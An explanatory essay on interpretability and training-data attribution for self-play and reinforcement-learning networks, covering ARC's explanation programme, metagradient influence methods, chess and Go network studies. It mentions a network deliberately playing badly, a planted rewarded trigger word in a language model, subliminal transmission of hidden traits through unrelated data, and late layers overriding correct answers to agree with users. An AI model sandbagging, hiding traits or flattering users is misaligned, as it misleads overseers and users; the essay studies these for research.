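ARC has succeeded most clearly with random objects, which need no advice. One problem is to find the probability that a random direction in space lies on the correct side of each of several randomly chosen planes. ARC has a mechanistic algorithm for this problem that competes with sampling. Similar methods work for random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices.

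For networks with random weights, ARC uses cumulants, statistics that include averages, variances, covariances and relationships among three or more quantities. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. With more computation, it can track more complicated relationships. In late 2025 ARC had an experimental demonstration and a proof that it was still checking. In its 2026 overview, ARC describes the method as more efficient than sampling on average over random weights. ARC has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for such networks.

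Trained networks are much harder. In earlier work on estimating the probability of rare outputs, methods that look inside the network beat naive sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, but the team then turned to simpler networks with random weights. The work closest to following a training run is a study of networks with one very wide hidden layer, where gradient descent trains only the connections from that layer to the output. The explainer receives a full record of the training and must produce its advice in time proportional to the record's length. ARC believes it can learn the necessary advice alongside the training, but when it described the work, it had only partly solved the problem of turning that advice into an estimate. The network learns a fixed target, so its training has no feedback loop.

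Self-play adds a difficulty that these results don't address. During a game, the same weights choose one move after another, and each move changes the next position. Predicting who wins is therefore more like analysing a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, than like analysing one pass through a layered network. The same is true of predicting what a language model will write token by token. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to analyse than random layered ones, because reusing the weights allows much more intricate structure. It thinks a solution for random recurrent networks might be major progress towards the general principle.

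In the discussion beneath *Returning to ARC*, ARC says that explaining a chess network would avoid the problem of unknown data but would otherwise be about as hard as explaining a language model. Predicting a match between two different programs also requires an explanation of each. Self-play requires only one explanation because both players use the same network.

An explanation of this kind wouldn't contain a sentence like "the network isn't trying to win". If the network played badly on purpose in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning would be lower there. One might also extract the rules of chess by asking the right question, though not in a form meant for people.

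ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own satisfaction. Its test cases include AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks for tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list, and it says explaining them would be a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have calculated the exact accuracy of several of these networks from their weights, including one with 432 weights, but has kept the code private.

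Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. Matolcsi, who recalls colleagues giving 10% to 20%, puts the chance at roughly zero. Christiano also thinks there is a good chance that, if the approach fails, ARC will know within six to twelve months. ARC says it is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training.

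## Tracing one trait back through the loop

People often want to explain one trait rather than the whole network, such as why a chess network tends to play the Berlin defence or why a language model uses an odd phrase. Training-data attribution looks for the data that caused the trait. It doesn't explain how the network produces the trait, but it raises a smaller version of the main question: how much of the training do we have to revisit to find a cause?

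### Influence in a fixed dataset

Most attribution methods estimate how a trait would have changed if a certain example had been missing from the training data. Retraining without the example would give the answer, but nobody can afford to retrain a large network once per example. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. Give each example *z*ᵢ an importance *a*ᵢ that multiplies its loss. Normal training sets every importance to 1, and an importance of 0 removes the example. Let φ be the trait, measured on the trained weights *w*(*a*). The influence of example *i* is the derivative

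$$I_i = \frac{\partial\, \varphi(w(a))}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{a=1}$$

and removing a set of examples should change the trait by about minus the sum of their influences.

If the loss is shaped like a bowl and training finds its lowest point, the influence has a simple formula. The gradients of all the examples add up to zero at the lowest point, and they must still do so after a small change in *a*ᵢ. This gives

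$$I_i = -\nabla \varphi(w)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i; w)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Suppose a model has one weight and fits the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with squared error, so the weight ends up at their mean, 3. The influence of the 6 on the weight is 1, so the formula predicts a weight of 2 without it. The true answer is 1.5. The formula is a straight-line approximation and works best when the removed examples are a small part of the data.

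Approximations based on this formula often fail for deep networks, whose loss isn't bowl-shaped. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random sets of 1% of the images used to train a small image classifier. The best earlier estimates had a correlation of only 0.25 with the losses of the retrained networks. Their method reached 0.96, and 0.97 for a language model with two billion weights, though its estimates became less accurate when they removed much more data.

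MAGIC computes the influence exactly by working backwards through the whole training run:

$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial w_t} = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial w_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial w_t}$$

The calculation starts with the effect of the final weights on the trait, then finds the effect of the weights one step earlier, and so on back to the start of training. At each step it also finds the effect of every example in the batch. A derivative taken through training in this way is called a metagradient.

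The calculation needs the weights from every step, in reverse order. Saving them all for AlphaZero's 700,000 steps would take 56 terabytes, assuming 20 million weights of four bytes each. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reduce the memory needed in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) by saving a few checkpoints and recomputing the rest. In a run of 10,000 steps, for example, the algorithm could save every hundredth state. It would then repeat the last 100 steps from the checkpoint before them, work backwards through them, delete those states and move on to the previous 100. It would never hold more than about 200 states at once, and it would repeat each update only once.

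Their algorithm, REPLAY, applies this idea at several levels. If it divides the run into *k* segments at each level, it stores on the order of *k* log*ₖ* *T* states and runs the training 1 + log*ₖ* *T* times. For 700,000 steps, *k* = 2 requires roughly 40 stored states and 20 runs, while *k* = 837 requires roughly 1,700 states and three runs. Every repetition has to produce exactly the same weights. REPLAY repeats only the updates, because the dataset already exists.

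In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that tracing each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to trace many predictions. One backward pass can trace any weighted sum of predictions, so they trace a few well-chosen sums and estimate the individual influences from those.

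A more serious limitation is that ordinary training often reacts erratically to small changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally unhelpful, so they had to modify the routines first. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of preliminary training can be enough to fix this, but then the method can't trace anything to the data from those steps. Anyone who wants exact influences may therefore have to plan for them before training begins.

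### Two paths through the loop

With a fixed dataset, one can remove an example without changing the others. In self-play, removing a game changes the next version of the network, which then plays different games. Removing the game therefore affects the final weights in two ways, because later updates start from different weights and use different data.

The path through new data is hard to handle with calculus because a network samples its moves. Suppose it opens with the king's pawn whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. If the number is 0.35, slightly changing the 0.6 threshold doesn't change the move or the game. If the number is 0.5999, a tiny change in the threshold can lead to a completely different game. The derivative of the game is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist where the move changes.

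Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, use the probabilities of rollouts instead, because these change smoothly with the weights. Let Δₜ be the change in the weights at step *t* that results from giving one earlier rollout slightly less importance. With one update per round, their equation becomes

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \underbrace{(I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta_t}_{\text{same data}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(w_t)}\big[\nabla \ell(z; w_t)\, \nabla \log q_{w_t}(z)^\top\big]\Delta_t}_{\text{changed data}}$$

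Here *I* is the identity matrix, *H*ₜ is the average matrix of second derivatives, and *q* is the probability of a rollout. The first term describes how the difference in the weights would develop if the later data stayed the same. The second term adds up the gradients of all possible rollouts, each multiplied by the change in its probability.

The coin example from the beginning shows what happens without the second term. The best fit to data produced under weight *w* is μ + 0.25*w*. Suppose the forecaster now moves only halfway from the old weight to the best fit in each round:

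$$w' = 0.5\,w + 0.5\,(\mu + 0.25\,w)$$

Suppose an unusual batch in round 1 raises the weight by 0.1. After round 2, the weight is 0.05 higher because the forecaster keeps half of the old weight, and another 0.0125 higher because the raised forecast changed the coin. The total effect is 0.0625, so an estimate that ignores the new data is 20% too low. If the forecaster refits completely in each round, it keeps none of the old weight. The whole effect of 0.025 then comes through the new data, and the same estimate would be zero.

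The error grows with the number of rounds. After ten more rounds of moving halfway, the true effect is nine times the estimate, although less than 1% of the original change is left. Early data eventually stop mattering in a loop that converges like this one, but in a chaotic loop the effect of one rollout can grow until a straight-line approximation is useless.

Even a perfect version of Liu and colleagues' equation would describe only an average over the rollouts that might have followed. To find out what a particular run would have become without a certain game, someone would have to replay part of the training, resuming from the checkpoint before that game and generating all the later games again.

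### One round at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the second path by examining each round separately. Once a round's data exist, they are a fixed dataset for the updates in that round. For each record, which is one action in one situation, the method calculates

$$I_i = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla \varphi(w_j),\ \nabla \mathcal{L}(w_j, z_i) \big\rangle$$

The sum covers the updates in the round that used the record, and 𝓛 is the objective that training is meant to increase. The product is positive if the record moves the weights in a direction that strengthens the trait. The trait φ can be the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation, or an estimate of how well the policy performs.

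Hu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including a walking robot and a simulated motorway. On the motorway, they traced how a car learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records came from almost any situation in which slowing down had seemed to work or other actions had seemed to fail. Later, they came mostly from situations in which the car was also following another closely. Near the end of training, most influences were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise.

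The most harmful records usually came with a wrong estimate of how good the action had been. Removing harmful records in every round let training match ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. For a 2.7-billion-weight language model trained to write less toxic text, the total running time fell to about a quarter. These improvements are only indirect evidence that the method finds the causes of a trait, since removing misleading records would help even if the ranking of the others were poor.

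The method doesn't need any earlier rounds, but it also can't show why the car was producing useful records. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear interpretation in terms of what would have happened without a record. Looking at one round can even give the wrong sign for a record's effect. In a lunar landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful in the short term but improved the landing policy several rounds later.

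### Several rounds at once

Liu and colleagues tested both terms of their equation by removing 100 random sets of records from two rounds of training. For each set, they retrained 32 times without it and let the changed policies generate new data. For the small game FrozenLake, they removed single records instead of sets. The table shows how well the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones, with standard errors.

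| Task | One-round method | Several rounds, same data | Several rounds, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.192 ± 0.033 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |
| FrozenLake | 0.538 ± 0.165 | 0.461 ± 0.161 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

The changed data made practically no difference for the robots but seemed to matter in FrozenLake, though the uncertainty is large. The learning rate there was 50 times higher and the loss was much less curved, so the first term dampened changes less.

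Liu and colleagues also prove that the changed data can remain a modest correction over many rounds, but the proof requires a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds since the removed record, and AlphaZero's learning rate stayed constant for long periods. Two rounds of robot training are weak evidence about a run with hundreds of thousands of updates. Even the best estimates for the robots had correlations of only about 0.2, so they left most of what happened after the removals unpredicted.

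Exact metagradients would improve the estimate of the first term. If DeepMind had saved AlphaZero's games, tracing one trait with five times the computing used for the updates would have taken less than 2% of the original run's computing, because generating the games took far more than the updates did. But this calculation would treat the saved games as fixed and leave out the second path.

Nobody seems to have published exact metagradients for a complete training run that samples its own data. The closest applications cover part of the problem. *GUILD* (2026) collects data in rounds for a policy that learns by imitation, and differentiates through the policy's training to find the effect of each recorded trajectory. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026), a language model trains on data generated by a different model rather than its own. Metagradients through that training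 show which examples helped, and serve as rewards for the model that generated them.

### Looking for a planted cause in a language model

Researchers have begun to use attribution in the reinforcement learning of language models, mainly to choose better training data. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) describes using influence functions for this purpose as an open question. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses influence scores to filter out rollouts whose reasoning may be spurious even though the final answer earned a reward.

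Testing whether such scores locate the cause of a behaviour requires knowing the true cause, so Nautiyal (2026) planted one in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*. Nautiyal first gave a 1.5-billion-weight model ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT", then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. During the first 200 steps, about half of the answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT".

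The bonus caused the behaviour. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded answers from the training data and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

The attribution methods found when the model was learning, but not which answers taught it the word "QZXBT". When each method picked as many answers as had received the bonus, 38% to 42% of its picks were correct, compared with about 9% by chance. But a control that used only the size of the gradient in each step, with no information about "QZXBT", did just as well. In GRPO, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update. The bonus made rewards differ, so the steps with large gradients were often the steps with bonuses.

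Scoring each answer separately didn't solve the problem. At the checkpoint Nautiyal examined, most answers already contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. A simple measure of each answer's probability under the model therefore identified the behaviour at least as well as the gradients did. After a correction for this, one method ranked answers with the behaviour above those without it 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. The figure was 53% with a new set of answers from the same checkpoint. Nautiyal used the new answers as substitutes for the original rollouts because the training logs had kept only fingerprints of the text.

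Single tokens gave a more promising result. The gradient for "QZXBT" pointed partly in the expected direction in all three training runs, as long as Nautiyal calculated that direction from natural occurrences of the word. In the gradient of a complete answer, the other words obscured this signal. The study covers one small model and one artificial word. A trait such as flattery, which is spread over a whole answer, may be harder to trace. Still, retraining revealed a cause that methods needing less computation missed, so for now a partial replay may be the only reliable way to confirm one.

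### Traits that the data do not show

Sometimes the training data contain no visible sign of the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the design, a teacher model is instructed, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A student model trains on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes shows the same enthusiasm for cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

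The trait passes from teacher to student mainly when both start from the same weights. A model with two weights shows why. Suppose its answers about numbers depend on *w*₁ + *w*₂ and its liking for cats depends on *w*₁ alone. Both weights start at 0, and the teacher acquires its trait by raising *w*₁ to 0.1, which also shifts its answers about numbers by 0.1. A student that learns to match these answers by gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.05 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's liking for cats. If another student stored its liking for cats in a third weight, training on numbers would not change that weight.

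Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about teachers and students with the same initial weights, and the argument for one small step is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small Δ, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student reduces the squared difference, its weights move by

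$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

This result doesn't show how strongly a trait carries over, and training with many large steps could behave differently. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from an instruction, since the instruction changes the outputs without changing the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, which trains only thin added matrices. If that is right, a loop that trains all the weights may pass on fewer hidden traits. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders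 can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

In a self-training loop, teacher and student are nearly the same network, as in the theorem. But if they are identical and nothing scores the data, the average update is zero. Suppose a model says "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" otherwise. Training on a "cat" raises the model's score for "cat" by 0.3 units, and training on a "dog" lowers it by 0.7. These changes cancel on average because 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7, so only chance fluctuations remain.

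A loop can therefore pass on a systematic change only if something makes the data differ from the current policy's ordinary output. A verifier can favour some answers, a search can improve the moves, or the model can generate the data with an instruction that is removed before training. The data may also come from a slightly older version, which pulls the network back towards that version's behaviour.

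Reading the data may not reveal any of this. Explaining why a batch had a certain effect may require the checkpoint that generated it, along with the instructions, search and scores involved. It doesn't require the rounds before that checkpoint, because they could affect the batch only through the checkpoint's weights. The stepwise argument for building an explanation during training relies on the same fact. If a batch mixes data from several versions, as AlphaZero's did, explaining its effect requires each of them.

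Testing older checkpoints can show where the trait first appeared. If the trait persisted from then on and every checkpoint is still available, about 20 tests are enough to find that step among 700,000, since each test halves the range. A trait that comes and goes would take more tests, but finding it still wouldn't require replaying the training.

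## What has been read from finished networks

Anyone who has a finished network can also study what it computes without examining its training. This work uses the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Much of it concerns chess, because players and programmers have already described much of what good play involves.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* tests whether the network's activations contain ideas from human chess, although the network never saw a human game. The study defines a concept as any function that turns a position into a number, such as 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up terms such as material, mobility and king safety.

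For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value *c* from the activations **z** of one layer:

$$\min_{\mathbf{u},\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{u}^\top \mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert_1$$

The sum covers up to 100,000 positions from human games. The last term pushes most of the coefficients **u** to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the layer's 16,384 activations and can't do much calculating of its own. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 new positions and compared its squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

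$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat c_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar c)^2}$$

If a concept has the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the probe estimates 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5, then *r*² is 1 − 0.5/5, or 0.9.

After ten of the network's 20 layers, the probe predicted Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75, so its typical error was less than half that of guessing the average. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which requires some looking ahead. In the 12 positions where the probe's score for White most exceeded Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen, and the activations apparently already reflected this.

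The probes did poorly on some other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of a bishop's colour. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns that this doesn't prove the concept is absent, because a probe limited to a few activations can't easily track many pawns. A high score doesn't prove the concept is present either, since the probe may have found something that often occurs alongside it.

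This study made heavy use of the training history. The researchers trained new AlphaZero networks for a million steps each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so they could repeat the probes on earlier versions. Many concepts were barely readable until about step 32,000, then quickly became easier to read.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" fitted a formula to the network's forecast of the result, using only the difference in the number of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted piece values were close to those chess players use. When the formula used broader concepts instead, material and space began to matter by step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between checkpoints before he saw these results and described a similar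 order. In his view, the network misjudged material at 16,000 steps but judged it well at 32,000, and later versions mainly got better at judging attacks on the king.

The dates require checkpoints, but the finished network can be read with only its weights and some positions. The piece values still fall short of what ARC wants, because they were fitted to the network's outputs on 100,000 positions rather than derived from its mechanism. The probes also reveal little about the second half of the network, where most scores stop rising. When the researchers divided the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

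### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

A probe can find only what someone has defined in advance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore looked for concepts without defining them first. From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred continuation and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of a few activations that was either higher or lower throughout the preferred continuation than throughout the worse ones. Such a sum might represent the idea behind the preferred continuation.

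Schut and colleagues found many candidate concepts in AlphaZero, and its training history helped to filter them. They used positions in which AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker, so the concepts probably came from late in training. For each candidate, they found the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this checkpoint on some of these positions and tested it on the others. If the concept was useful, the checkpoint should learn more from its examples than from random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of good examples could achieve as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

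This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

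| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is encouraging, but four players and about 100 answers are not much evidence. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

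Nobody has fully put the concepts into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because the pawn has moved, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two have in common. The activations can be used to identify positions that belong together, but this doesn't yet explain how the network uses them to choose a move.

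### Looking ahead without a search

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's method. Some of its networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models, and they treat each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a token. Researchers can therefore ask which square holds particular information.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a Leela network with 109 million weights, with search switched off. The network had been trained on searches guided by an earlier Leela network, but they didn't use those data or any checkpoints. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller Leela network doesn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already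 have information about h4 when it chooses g6.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing one piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. This method, activation patching, shows how much the choice depends on the information stored there. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

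In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The third move, counting both players' moves, is White's rook move in the example. Patching the most influential square without a special role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the first move. Attention heads move information between squares, and this one often links the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that link, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

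These experiments are stronger evidence than probes alone because they change the network's choice. But Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the network's algorithm, and their puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square to which the first piece has just moved, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the look-ahead mechanism depends strongly on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent replies on the same square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves go to different squares, patching any single head has little effect. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. In puzzles with two good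 lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it considers both.

### Finding the right move and playing another

A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the same Leela network would choose if it skipped all the layers after a given layer. In a tournament between the resulting players, the rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last.

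In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranked the winning move highest but the final output ranked another move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, more than a third as many as the 23,601 solved puzzles they found with nearly the same filters. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 46%.

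The network's look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in these positions. Patching produced the same pattern, and probes read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The separate part of the network that forecasts the result also rated the position after the winning move higher in 97% of cases. Predicting the network's move from its look-ahead mechanism alone would therefore have failed in most or all of these positions.

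Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play in the late layers. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The result supports their explanation, but the intervention isn't very specific. With it, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and since many puzzles reward sacrifices, almost any change that makes play more aggressive might help.

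Sandmann and colleagues then asked whether the training loop had taught the network these mistakes. They ran the search used for self-play training on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move. If these positions had occurred in training, the update would have strengthened that move. They conclude that such positions probably never occurred in training, and that a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to them.

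This test required the training rules and one search per position, but no replay of the training. Finding out how the habit arose would require more of the training history. Leela's training data have an open licence, so someone could count how often similar sacrifices occurred in them. Sandmann and colleagues don't report such a count or identify the exact mechanism behind the preference for safe play.

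### Features throughout the network

Most of these studies examine one ability at a time. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to cover all the layers of a newer Leela network. They trained substitutes that imitate each layer using a large collection of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature has one recognizable meaning, unlike the network's individual units, which usually respond to several unrelated things.

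Because the rules of chess are exact, Lin and colleagues could test their descriptions by program. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit its description. Recall is the share of cases fitting the description in which the feature is active. The table gives a few of their examples:

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has a knight on this square | 100% | 100% |
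| The player's bishop can reach this square | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| The network's preferred move ends here | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| The network's preferred move starts here | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| The opponent's queen threatens checkmate here | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Descriptions of features that represent simple facts about the board are nearly perfect, while descriptions of features for tactical ideas are much less complete. Low recall means that a feature is inactive in many positions that fit its description. This doesn't necessarily make the description wrong, because several features may represent the same idea, each covering a narrower case than its description suggests. But predicting the network's behaviour would require describing those narrower cases too. The examples are also a selection, so they don't show how well one could describe a typical feature.

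Lin and colleagues removed features one at a time to trace how they affect one another and the final choice. In their main example, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute the error to features that overrate the defensive role of a pawn near White's king. This resembles the preference for safe play that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older Leela network. Lin and colleagues already knew that the network had misjudged the position when they explained its choice.

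Their method needs no checkpoints or self-play games. They trained the substitute layers on positions from human games on the website Lichess.

### Planning alone and pausing to think again

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in planning procedure. They used probes to read plans from its activations, then changed the activations to confirm that the plans affected its behaviour.

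Bush and colleagues also examined the training history and found that the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time, which supports the view that it uses this time to plan. The agent's planning strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal in parallel. This is only a qualitative description of the algorithm, far from a complete account that would let one calculate the agent's next move.

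There is less evidence on reasoning models. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares a base language model with a version tuned for reasoning and examines the tuned model's internal states before it writes "wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The study uses a crosscoder, which describes both models with one list of features and shows which features belong to only one of them.

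Many of the features that affected the probability of "wait" were present in both models. The features that raised it most mostly related to going back over earlier reasoning. Those that lowered it most related to restarting or concluding, and more of them existed only in the tuned model. When the researchers strengthened or weakened certain features, the model finished sooner or reasoned for longer.

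Such a comparison uses only the network before and after tuning, so it can't show when a feature appeared or which attempts produced it. It also can't tell whether a change came from the model learning from its own attempts or from copying another model's reasoning, since both are common ways to tune a model. The many shared features fit with the earlier evidence that training often makes existing steps more reliable, but a list of features doesn't show whether the model combines them in new ways.

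The late layers of language models can also override correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues cite work in which this happened because of misleading examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user. They leave open whether the same happens to solutions that a reasoning model has worked out mathematically.

### A weakness that self-play left in KataGo

All these methods start from behaviour that somebody already knew about or had a reason to examine, so they can miss weaknesses nobody has thought to look for. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they weren't good at Go in general. Their best-known strategy encircles a large group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo doesn't react until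 it is too late. The strategy is simple enough for human experts to use without a computer's help.

The rules of Go imply that a perfect player couldn't lose in this way, but they don't show where KataGo falls short of perfection. Ordinary play didn't reveal this weakness either. Self-play gave KataGo little incentive to try a strategy that loses to a competent defence, so the weakness could remain even after an enormous number of games.

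Wang and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo by playing against the finished program. They didn't need to replay its training, but they also didn't derive the weakness from its weights. Their win rate shows that KataGo fails, and the winning strategy shows roughly when, but neither shows which computation goes wrong.

The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without additional training, so the weakness probably did not come from an accident in one run, such as an unlucky seed. Replaying KataGo's training would probably reproduce the weakness without showing what the programs have in common. The weakness also persisted after KataGo trained against the attack, so a simple lack of examples is not the whole explanation, although the new training may have covered too few variations of the strategy.

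An explanation from the weights would identify the calculation that produces the wrong evaluation of the encircled group and predict which other positions cause the same mistake. An explanation from the data would show which kinds of positions training must include for the network to evaluate such groups correctly. The attack provides neither explanation, but it gives anyone seeking one a clear failure to study.

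### The distance to a full prediction

The natural test of an explanation in ARC's sense would be to calculate how often a trained network wins without watching it play, but nobody in these studies tried this. Most of the methods require running the network. For example, the probe that identifies the third move in Leela's puzzles uses the network's activations for each position, and computing those activations is most of the computation involved in choosing its move.

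The choice of positions is another limitation. The probes for AlphaZero and the features of Lin and colleagues came from human games, and the work on look-ahead used puzzles from a website for human players. A description that fits these positions may fail in positions that neither people nor copies of the network normally reach, which is where KataGo's weakness was. Predicting that weakness would have required knowing how the network evaluates large encircled groups in general, including ones that had never come up in play.
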